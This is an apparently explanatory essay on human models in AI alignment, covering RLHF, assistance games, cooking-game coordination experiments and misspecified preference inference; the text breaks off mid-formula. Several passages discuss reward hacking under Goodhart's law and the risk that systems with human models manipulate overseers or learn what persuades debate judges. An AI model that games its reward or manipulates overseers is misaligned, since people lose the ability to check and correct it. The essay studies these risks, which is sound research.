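# Human models in AI alignment: their usefulness and their risks

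## What a human model is and how the dispute began

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Many proposals for solving it give the system a representation of people, such as what they prefer, how they decide, or what they would approve of. Researchers call this a human model. The system can use it to work out which behaviour would be useful, which is very hard to specify by hand. But the model also contains information about the people who have to check the system's work. Since 2019 a small group of alignment researchers has debated whether the usefulness of human models justifies that risk.

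This checking is called oversight. People look at what a system does, produces or computes, and correct it. Because AI agents now carry out chains of action too long for a person to approve each step, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at chosen points, along with monitoring, review in batches and help from other AI systems. A harder version of the problem is called scalable oversight. Bowman and colleagues defined it in 2022 as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills the task needs, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) repeats their wording.

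### Learning from human feedback

The best-known human model comes from a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not define "better" in code, and the method relies on this ability. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces RLHF to Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained Atari-playing and robotic agents on people's choices between pairs of examples. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues scaled the method up to language models with InstructGPT.

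*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. Then they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the model they started with.

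The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r_\phi(x,y)$. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a person will prefer the first answer, by the formula that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices that people made. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so no particular score means "good". Lambert notes that if both answers are wrong and the annotator picks the less wrong one, it goes into the data as the winner.

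In the last step, the reward model stands in for the people. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that from then on the system maximises a model of human judgement, no longer the judgement itself. Goodhart's law therefore applies. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

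*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) includes a small example, with made-up numbers, in which a system can give three answers to a prompt. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% some irrelevant feature that the reward model happens to score highly.

| Answer | Share of outputs before training | True acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
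| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward would satisfy anyone who tested it on ordinary outputs, because A is better than B and gets the higher reward, and C almost never appears. But a system trained to maximize the reward will give answer C every time. Training therefore raises the reward while lowering average acceptability from about 0.74 to 0.4.

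Optimising a proxy does not always go this badly. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors compared with how often the true goal takes very large values. If extreme errors are rarer, choosing higher-scoring outputs keeps improving results. As they become relatively more common, further optimisation first stops helping and then does harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the harmful pattern in experiments in 2023, where the proxy score kept rising while the true score peaked and then fell. Their "true" score came from another fixed reward model that stood in for human labels, a limitation that *The Veto Variable* flags. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect with real people.

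### Actual preferences and evaluation procedures

"Human model" got its present meaning in alignment from *Thoughts on Human Models*, a February 2019 essay by Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Kumar and Garrabrant use the term for models that a system learns from expressions of human values, such as stated preferences, observed behaviour or approval, and for models that imitate some other part of human thinking or behaviour without explicitly aiming to capture preferences. In the broad sense that the debate needs, a human model is any representation of human preferences, judgement, thinking or behaviour inside an AI system, whether somebody built it on purpose or the system learned it from data.

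Kumar and Garrabrant then distinguish actual preferences from evaluation procedures. Actual preferences are what people would want on reflection, and people themselves may not have full access to them. Evaluation procedures are usable stand-ins for those preferences, such as approval, ratings, or what looks good to someone with limited time and information. The goal is to satisfy actual preferences, but Kumar and Garrabrant class human models with the evaluation procedures. Their example is a highly accurate model of people's yes-or-no approval of described outcomes.

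Even a highly accurate model of human approval can't close the gap between what people approve of and what they actually want. Suppose an annotator compares two answers, one of which cites a court case that does not exist. She has no time to look it up, and she prefers that answer because it seems well researched. A reward model that predicts her choice perfectly has learned her mistake. More data of the same kind would help the model predict her ratings without bringing those ratings any closer to her actual preferences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses $r^*$ for what the developers really want and $\tilde r$ for the reward they train on. Nobody observes $r^*$, so developers have to build $\tilde r$ from things they can observe, such as annotations, labels from other AI systems or automatic checks.

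Ratings also depend on how they are collected, so a reward model trained on them partly learns the effects of the interface and of annotator fatigue. Lambert points out that the way a screen displays the options changes what people choose, that a person's preferences can shift while labeling many examples in a row, and that a single score combines many separate considerations.

One commenter on the essay objected to this distinction, arguing that "real" human values are a theoretical abstraction with no existence apart from somebody's model of them. A transit system can be judged by measures that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as reliability and travel time, but nobody has a comparably short list for human values in general. That seems right, and it makes actual preferences hard to use as a standard to measure against, but the idea of them is still useful. The annotator would change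 her mind if she found out about the court case, which is enough to show that her rating differed from what she wanted.

### Five kinds of human model

The broad definition covers some quite different objects.

- A reward model predicts which outputs people will prefer. The one behind InstructGPT is an example.
- An imitation of a person predicts what someone would do and can act in their place. Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning About Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained a model to mimic human play in a cooperative cooking game and used it as a partner for other agents. Agents that had trained only with copies of themselves did significantly worse with this partner than agents designed to play with it.
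- A model of the current user represents the particular person on the other side of the conversation. Lambert gives the case of somebody who writes that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. A system that answers with reassurance and one small task, where it might have given a brisk list of tips, is using information about that person's state.
- A model of the overseer's beliefs represents what the person doing the checking thinks has happened, which may be false. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes to build one deliberately, so that a system can interpret feedback from people who have misunderstood what it did.
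- Implicit knowledge comes in with human text, without anybody designing a component for it. Lambert shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, before any training to answer questions, continued a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush and then ran on through the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note about the calendar for 2009. It was predicting what people put on web pages.

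The model of the overseer's beliefs doesn't fit well with the claim that human models capture only evaluation procedures, because its purpose is to infer what the overseer values from their feedback. But this inference requires assumptions about what the overseer believed, and the proposal includes an analysis of when those values remain ambiguous. The imitation doesn't fit the claim well either, because a copy of how someone plays a cooking game is not a procedure for evaluating anything. Kumar and Garrabrant's two-way split fits models of approval well and the other models more loosely.

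### Hard cases

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules and the results of games against itself, without records of human play. By any ordinary standard, it does not model people. But people invented Go, and Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, is a similar case, though its training data contains slightly more information about people. It learned from structures that laboratories had measured, and laboratories choose which proteins to study. Those choices reflect human interests, but only an unusual definition would count that as a model of a person.

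A system that designs mass transit for a new city is harder to classify, and Kumar and Garrabrant use it as their main example. The network is for people, so it is difficult even to state the task without saying something about them. A good design depends on where they will want to travel and how long they are willing to wait. Under the broad definition, a forecast of passenger numbers is already a human model. But it differs greatly from a forecast of which designs the city's reviewers will approve, and a planner could predict passenger numbers with hardly any model of the reviewers.

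At the other end, a chatbot clearly models humans. It learned from an enormous amount of human writing, annotators then rated its answers, and its job is to respond to whoever is typing.

A yes-or-no test puts the transit planner and the chatbot in the same category and hides most of the interesting differences between them. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, has argued for rating human modelling on a scale, say from 0 to 10. He thinks a system's place on the scale depends mainly on the task people give it, and less on the source of its training feedback. A system that designs transistors will mostly learn about transistors even if people supervise its training, while a system that sells things has to learn about customers however it is trained. Garrabrant replied that supervisors pass on a good deal of information about themselves when they judge a system's reasoning as well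 as its conclusions. Shah accepted this for tasks like physics.

The scale fits the four cases better than the original framing did. Kumar and Garrabrant had described the choice as a "configuration bit" for designers to set early, reasoning that designers should model humans very well if doing so is a good idea and not at all if it is a bad one. Somebody who accepts the scale can still want to stay near zero, but can no longer hope to reach exactly zero.

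Nobody has a good way to measure how much a system models humans. The obvious candidate is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, which Kumar and Garrabrant use throughout their essay. Taken literally, this measure is too broad, because AlphaFold and a biochemist share a lot of information simply by both knowing about proteins. One suggestion is to count only the information they still share once the physical facts they have in common are taken as given. Garrabrant has said that he never meant raw mutual information as the test, and that the right concept may not have been invented yet.

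### The 2019 essay and the 2021 conversation

Kumar and Garrabrant wrote their essay because they thought the field had drifted toward approaches that rely on human models. The leading proposals they listed included debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system helps a person whose goal it has to infer. The usual version of each proposal had human modelling built into its basic set-up. Much of the work that avoided human models was theoretical, such as MIRI's research on the foundations of agency. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted concrete engineering approaches that someone could try, with next steps. Among other reasons for avoiding human models, they argued that such models could weaken checks on a system's output, make manipulation easier and make the consequences of bugs worse. They said these arguments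 were not meant to be decisive, and they spent a good part of the essay on the difficulties of doing without human models.

The essay did not catch on as Garrabrant had hoped. It finished low when users of the forum LessWrong voted on the best posts of 2019. Garrabrant thought this was because he and Kumar had told people that nearly every concrete plan for safe AI might be relying on something harmful, but had no alternative to offer when asked. Shah had a more basic disagreement. He thought AI systems were going to contain human models, because a system can't be of much use to people without a lot of information about what they want, and that researchers should work out how to deal with this.

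The two men discussed it in a recorded conversation on 28 February 2021, and a transcript appeared that August. By then Garrabrant's main argument had shifted to oversight. He thought people might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but he was much less hopeful that they could tell harmless thinking about people from manipulation.

In 2019, researchers could still see human models as something AI developers might choose to avoid. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested steering research so that advanced AI would be less likely to develop them by default. They noted that a system trained in a computer-generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop them than one trained on human text and video. Developers instead trained today's general-purpose language models on vast amounts of human text, so these systems have extensive human models before anyone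 rates their outputs.

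## Why alignment methods use human models

Alignment researchers were building methods around human models before today's language models existed, because a model of people seems to offer a way around the specification problem. This is the problem of telling a system exactly what people want, and only that. Nobody knows how to write down everything people want from a capable system.

Rohin Shah gave the argument in a reply to Kumar and Garrabrant's essay. It has three premises.

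1. Of all the things a capable system could do, only a small part is useful to anyone.
2. Picking out the useful part takes information about what people want.
3. A system that holds this information, and can use it, models people to some degree.

A useful system models people to some degree. Shah thought the most useful systems would be those that had the most information about what people want and interpreted it correctly, so a developer who keeps human models out also limits what the system can do.

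### Counting the information in bits

Shah measured the information in bits. One bit halves the number of possibilities. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a system could behave in 1,024 equally likely ways and people want exactly one of them. Singling it out takes 10 bits, because $2^{10} = 1024$. A rule against side effects, such as breaking things on the way to a goal, might supply 2 of those bits. It would remove three quarters of the behaviours and leave 256, and the other 8 bits would have to come from somewhere else.

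People would usually accept any of several behaviours. If any $K$ of the $N$ possible behaviours would do, the information needed falls to $\log_2(N/K)$. With four acceptable behaviours, that is 8 bits, or 6 once the rule is in place. A system that had only the rule and chose at random among the 256 behaviours it allows would do something useful about 1.6% of the time. Shah thought much of the safety work that seems to avoid human models, such as limits on side effects or sealed environments, was similar in that it can make a system safer, but somebody still has to make the system useful.

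The system also has to interpret the bits correctly. Shah worried that a side-effect penalty strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would produce a system that never does anything. In the example, the system would treat a 2-bit rule as if it carried all 10 bits, and the only behaviour left would be standing still.

A robot can get information about people's preferences without anyone stating them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah et al., 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Suppose an intact vase stands on a robot's shortest path to the door. If the people who use the room didn't care about the vase, somebody would probably have knocked it over by now. The paper's algorithm infers the preferences that would explain the state of the room. The robot learns more this way than from a blanket rule against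 side effects, because it can distinguish the changes people mind from the ones they don't. But the inference itself uses a human model, since it needs an assumption about how people with given preferences act.

Everyday requests can also leave out what the user wants. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, gives the example of a user who asks for help filing a tax return. The user might want a tax adviser, want to fill in the form now, or want to learn how filing works. If these three readings are equally likely, the request lacks about 1.6 bits of the information needed to identify the right one, and a system that can infer the user's intentions can supply it. Street adds that the benefit depends on how accurate the inference is.

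The first premise is hard to dispute. The second doesn't specify who holds the information. A person could keep it and pick from 256 designs that the system proposes, all of which obey the rule. That might work for logos, but it won't work for a task with a thousand such choices in a row, so designers want the information inside the system. The third premise is nearly true by definition if "human model" covers any representation of human preferences, but it doesn't specify what kind of human model is needed. The transit planner has to know about passengers, and hardly anything about the city's reviewers. The argument is therefore a good reason to put information about preferences into a system, but a much weaker reason to give it a model of the people who check its work, although some of the leading methods produce such a model anyway.

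### The human model in an assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced the best-known assistance game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and an AI assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it rewards. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the shared reward as

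$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the environment, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the actions of the human and the assistant, and $\theta$ stands for the goal. In a coding task, $\theta$ might be a set of tests that the finished program has to pass. The person's policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ gives the probability of each action for somebody with goal $\theta$. The assistant's policy $\pi_R(a^R \mid h)$ can depend only on the history $h$ of states and actions so far, because the assistant never sees $\theta$. Their joint score is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

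$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a_t^H,a_t^R;\theta)\Big]$$

For a given human policy, the best assistant is the one that makes $J$ as large as possible. To do that, it has to work out the goal from what the person does. Bayes' rule gives the step:

$$P(\theta\mid h)\;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_t \pi_H(a_t^H\mid s_t,\theta)$$

Suppose a person is building a wall and is equally likely to want stone or wood. The human model, $\pi_H$, predicts that she picks up a stone block 90% of the time if she wants a stone wall and 20% of the time if she wants a wooden one. After she picks up one stone block, the probability that she wants a stone wall rises from 50% to about 82%. After a second, it is about 95%. If the model had predicted the same percentage for both goals, the probability would have stayed at 50% however many stone blocks she picked up. An assistance game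 therefore needs a human model, because without one the assistant cannot infer a person's goals from her actions.

The person has a reason to change her behaviour too. One of the original results, summarised in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is that performing the task as well as she can on her own is generally not her best strategy, because teaching the robot can lead to a better outcome. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a way to compute solutions with much less computation, which also let them relax the assumption that the human is rational. In the larger problems they could now solve, the human player taught, and the robot did better for her by interpreting her actions as teaching. The human player was a computed policy, however, so this result doesn't show whether real people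 teach in the way such a robot expects.

### Reward modelling, amplification and debate

In reward modelling, the reward model is the human model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a version in which people keep comparing short segments of the system's behaviour as training progresses, so they judge its current behaviour as well as its early behaviour.

A choice between two segments carries at most one bit, so singling out one behaviour in 1,024 takes at least ten comparisons. Real choices carry less information. If people pick the better segment 73% of the time, and there is no other evidence about which one is better, each choice carries about 0.16 bits, and ten bits takes more than sixty choices. A reward model makes learning from comparisons practical because it can generalise from the segments people saw to the far larger number they didn't.

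Paul Christiano proposed iterated amplification in 2016 and 2017. Suppose the question is whether a bridge design is safe. A person splits it into smaller questions, perhaps about the loads and the steel, gives each one to a copy of the current AI system, and combines the answers. Together they are slower than the system alone, but they should give better answers. Developers then train a new system to produce those answers directly, and in the next round the person works with copies of the new system. At each stage the system learns what a person would conclude with a lot of help, so the human model is an imitation of a person with assistants.

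It is less clear how much the system would have to know about people. Garrabrant thought that if the people followed a fixed procedure, such as one for solving equations, the system might learn the procedure and little else about them, apart from what their oversight reveals.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue against each other, a human judge decides which argued better, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Developers don't have to build a human model for this, but a debater wins by persuading the judge, so training favours any knowledge of what judges find convincing. If training takes more debates than people can judge, developers will also need a reward model to predict the verdicts. In both cases the model is of an overseer, the kind of human model that the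 specification argument supports least.

### Cooking with a partner

Experiments can partly answer whether human models make systems more useful, and much of the evidence comes from the cooking game Overcooked. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that over 700 papers use the game to study cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Two cooks share a small kitchen. In the version that Carroll and colleagues built in 2019, the cooks put three onions in a pot, let them cook, and serve the soup, and both cooks receive 20 points.

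Carroll and colleagues expected self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, to fail as a way to train a cook. It was the obvious method and had worked well in Go, but a partner's mistakes don't help an agent the way a competitor's do. In one of their two small examples, an agent that plans for the worst against an opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the other, an agent that counts on its partner to choose the best option expects 8 points and gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

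Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and split the recordings in two. They trained a network on each half to copy what the people did (behaviour cloning). They used one clone as a training partner for a new agent and the other as a substitute for people in simulated tests. In those tests, the new agent did far better than agents trained by self-play. Then 60 people recruited online played all five kitchens, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the clone earned significantly more than an agent trained by self-play (p = 0.01) and one trained in a population of agents (p < 0.01). Its advantage was smaller than in simulation and appeared in three kitchens. In the other two, it roughly tied with the better of its rivals. Carroll and colleagues blamed some of the weaker results on the clone, which was a very poor model of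 people in two of the kitchens.

The researchers also raised another explanation, though they thought it unlikely. The clone behaved more erratically than a trained agent, so it may have helped only by exposing its partner to a wider range of situations, not because it resembled people.

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, gave that explanation considerable support. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, saved each one at the start, middle and end of training, and then trained a new agent to cooperate with all the saved versions. The separate runs produced different habits, such as which way to step when two cooks meet, and the early versions played like beginners. In tests with 114 people, the new agent delivered significantly more soups than one that had trained with a human clone, and people preferred it as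 a partner. When the earlier versions were left out of training, average deliveries alongside a randomly initialised partner fell from 8.6 to 1.0.

This is good evidence that variety can replace a mediocre human model, but weaker evidence that it can replace a good one. The clone in the comparison was trained on half of only five recorded games per kitchen. Strouse and colleagues also used some human data themselves, since a second clone was among the test partners that helped them select agents for the study with people.

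Their method also needs a known, fixed reward, and they point out that it doesn't infer people's preferences in general. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows how this can fail. A player who dislikes onions collects only tomatoes, but the agent still adds onions to the pot, and the mixed soup is worth nothing.

Newer work has mostly continued in the same direction. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that training with a range of imperfect partners also carried over to games with 40 people. Zhang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners, which is close to an experiment Carroll and colleagues had said they wanted to run. Zhang's group tested their agent with 73 people in two kitchens it had never trained in. The agent scored higher on average than five other methods, and people rated it the most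 adaptable. None of the other methods had trained with a human clone, so the study doesn't repeat the 2019 comparison.

Zhang and colleagues had the agent predict the next state of the kitchen, which depends partly on what its partner does. Without any human data, it learned to predict people's movements better than chance. A simple classifier could also estimate a partner's skill from the agent's internal state, and for people these estimates loosely matched the experience they reported. In one situation, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but with a beginner it finished filling the other pot so that at least one soup would get made. Under the broad definition, the agent had learned a human model, although leaving human data out of training did keep it from copying anyone.

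### Helping with an unknown goal

Every agent in those kitchens trained on a known goal, but the specification argument is about systems that don't know the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues tested that case in Minecraft, a game in which players build things out of blocks. A person and an assistant build a house together, but only the person sees the blueprint. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either of them earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, which would amount to about 1,330 bits if they were all equally likely. But houses have features in common, such as walls and roofs, so an assistant can guess a lot from a few blocks.

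Laidlaw and colleagues first built eight human models that could be used to train the assistant. Two were trained with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. This approach assumes that people act more or less optimally. Three were clones, trained to imitate five people from 18 recorded sessions. The people built alone in half of the sessions and with an experienced player's help in the other half. The last three combined a clone with planning, so they looked ahead for rewarding moves but favoured the ones a person was likely to make. The table compares four of the eight with real people building alone.

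| Human model | Prediction error (cross-entropy) | House finished after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning with search (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone, all sessions | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with planning, all sessions | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The two optimal builders were bad at predicting people and built much too fast. The plain clone predicted people best, but its small errors seem to have piled up, and it fell behind. Adding planning to the clone fixed most of that. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with optimal builders did worst, and those trained with planning clones did best overall. Only the human model differed between assistants, so this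 is the most direct evidence in the study that a better human model makes a better assistant, although the partners in this comparison were all simulated.

Ordinary reinforcement learning could not produce a useful assistant. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about the house were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build little or nothing. The paper's algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. One network predicts both the finished house and the person's next action, and a search procedure uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves. The assistant therefore has its own human model, in addition to the one it trained with. Working with a simulated person, it built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3% and reduced the person's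 actions by four.

Sixteen people then each built one house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions in varying order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with a human expert. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Several were impressed that when someone corrected a mistake by breaking one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant would break other misplaced ones.

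This is a success for assistance games, but on a small scale and against a fairly weak baseline. The imitator had only nine sessions of expert help to copy, although it had first trained on 10,000 simulated games. The imitator also corresponds to the stage before RLHF, so the study did not compare assistance games with RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF would have required people to judge single moves, which is difficult because it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up.

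A bigger limitation is that the training software scored the assistant against a known correct house. Most of what people ask a chatbot to do has no such answer to score against. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using a large set of written task descriptions instead, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the task was done. The assistant's quality would then be limited by how well those two models imitate the user and judge the result.

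### Tasks with an exact test

Some valuable tasks don't seem to require human models. Researchers can score a predicted protein structure against one measured in a laboratory. Garrabrant pointed to problems that a computer could in principle solve by brute force, such as Go and perhaps differential equations. In these cases people can state exactly what counts as success. They supply that information as a rule or a measurement, so the system doesn't need to learn anything more about its designers. Shah accepts that such systems are technically possible and gives AlphaFold as an example.

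The objection defeats the claim that every useful system needs a substantial human model. How widely it applies depends on how much of a task the exact test covers. A system might find molecules that bind to a certain protein without any information about patients. Which of those molecules would make a good medicine depends partly on the side effects patients will accept. If there are only a few candidates, doctors and patients can choose among them, and the system still needs no information about patients. The objection is weak when the unknown part of the task is what the person wants. The Minecraft assistant, for example, could have placed blocks perfectly and still been unable to tell which house to build.

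## What follows when the human model is wrong

The assistant in the wall-building example assumed that people who want a wooden wall pick up stone 20% of the time. Suppose the real figure is 70%, because wooden walls need stone foundations. Someone who wants a wooden wall picks up ten blocks, seven of them stone. The assistant becomes almost 99% sure that she wants a stone wall, and watching her for longer would usually make the assistant more sure.

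Researchers call a human model misspecified when the link it assumes from preferences to behaviour differs from the real one. Building a better model can help, but how much depends on what "better" means and on what the system does with the model.

### Reading preferences from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from what someone does to a reward function that would explain it. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three models of human choice that most algorithms use. People may act optimally, they may follow a rule called Boltzmann rationality, or they may maximise reward while keeping their behaviour as random as they can. The Boltzmann rule is

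$$P(a)\propto e^{\beta Q(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is how much option $a$ is worth to the person, including its consequences, and $\beta$ is how reliably they choose. At $\beta=0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they pick the best option more consistently. With two options, the rule becomes $\sigma(\beta(Q_1-Q_2))$. The reward model in RLHF uses the same formula with $\beta$ set to 1.

Suppose a traveller picks a quiet hotel room over a noisy one 73% of the time. Since $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, $\beta$ times the difference in value between the rooms is 1. We can infer only this product from her choices. If $\beta$ is 1, quiet is worth 1 unit to her. If $\beta$ is 0.2, quiet is worth 5, and she picks the noisy room so often because she chooses carelessly.

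Getting $\beta$ wrong by the same factor everywhere does little harm, because it multiplies every inferred value by the same number without changing their order. But people are more careful at some times than at others. Say she made those choices late at night, with $\beta=0.2$, so quiet is really worth 5. In the morning, with $\beta=1$, she picks a sea view over a view of the car park 95% of the time, so the sea view is worth 3. A system that assumes $\beta=1$ throughout will value quiet at 1 and the sea view at 3, and book her a noisy room facing the sea even though she values quiet more.

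The Boltzmann rule also assumes that people make a mistake less often the more reward they lose by it. Many human errors don't follow that pattern. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a short-sighted person in a grid world. She walks to a small nearby reward because she looks only a few steps ahead and never considers the large one further away. A system that assumes the Boltzmann rule would infer that she values the nearby reward not much less than the distant one, because a Boltzmann chooser would take her path only if that were true.

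In simulations, Chan and colleagues found that wrongly assuming the Boltzmann rule damaged the inference far more than the irrationality did. When the robot had the correct model of the person's irrationality, irrational behaviour sometimes even helped. The hotel example suggests one reason. A traveller who always took the quiet room would reveal that she prefers quiet, but not how strongly. The simulation results are good evidence for the "better human model" reply, provided that somebody can find out which mistakes a person makes.

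### What behaviour cannot settle

It is difficult to tell from behaviour alone whether a human model is wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi=p(R)$, and has to infer both parts from it, but many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour.

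| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | $R$ | She likes quiet and picks what she likes |
| Anti-rational | $-R$ | She hates quiet and always picks what she likes least |
| Indifferent | 0 | She wants nothing and would act this way whatever she wanted |
| Greedy | 1 for each action she takes, 0 for any other | She wants to do exactly what she does, at every moment |

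The claim in the second row has a one-line proof. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that responds to each reward as $p$ would respond to the negative of that reward. Then $-p$ applied to $-R$ gives the same behaviour as $p$ applied to $R$. The proof also works if $p$ has many ordinary human biases.

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this would help, measuring the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward generates the behaviour for any pair that fits, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The indifferent and greedy pairs consist of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as possible. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original,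 since it only adds two minus signs.

A realistic account of a person seems to need much more detail, such as how strongly anchoring affects her and why it seems to affect prices for chocolate more than prices for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an account is therefore more complex than the absurd ones, but they call this a conjecture. They do show that penalising programs for taking a long time to run does not fix the simplicity test. Their result also assumes a programming language in which operations like adding a minus sign are short. Someone could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest program, but only if they already knew the right answer.

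Their analysis assumes that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. More data therefore cannot help, and neither can more accurate predictions, since all four rows of the table predict the traveller's behaviour perfectly. A better human model has to correctly separate what she wants from how she errs, and testing its predictions cannot show whether it has done so.

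Extra assumptions can break the tie. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions, because they concern which preferences and ways of choosing count as reasonable, and observation alone cannot supply them. One such assumption is that people do better by their own standards than they would by choosing at random, which rules out the anti-rational and indifferent rows. Another is that people want outcomes, such as a night's sleep, and don't value each action merely because they perform it, which rules out the greedy row.

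Evidence from inside the person's brain could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand and decides to call Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could show which goal she had, as long as the reader knew what the variables stood for. Working out the equivalent for a human brain is a separate research problem.

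The anti-rational traveller is probably the least important part of this result in practice, because hardly anyone would object to the assumption that excludes her. Less extreme cases are harder. Someone who buys a lottery ticket every week may enjoy the daydream or may overestimate the odds, and both accounts describe a roughly rational person. A helpful system should leave her alone if she enjoys the daydream, and perhaps mention the odds if she overestimates them. Friends often agree about cases like this, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share normative assumptions, but nobody has written those assumptions down in a form that a machine could use. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

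### How much a small error costs

Since no human model will be perfect, it matters a great deal whether a nearly right one gives nearly right preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, got two answers, the first of which was pessimistic. They proved that for any problem with continuous actions, any assumed human model and any set of recorded actions, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. The recorded actions are the ones this person is most likely to take, so unlucky data doesn't explain the error.

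The proof uses a hypothetical person who departs from the model only at the exact actions in the recording. In the paper's example, someone chooses a number between 0 and 1. She behaves as the model predicts, except that if she has a particular sort of goal, she is vastly more likely to choose a number in a tiny interval around the recorded one. Real people have no reason to behave like this, and Hong and colleagues don't expect them to.

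Their second answer was a guarantee that holds under an extra condition:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

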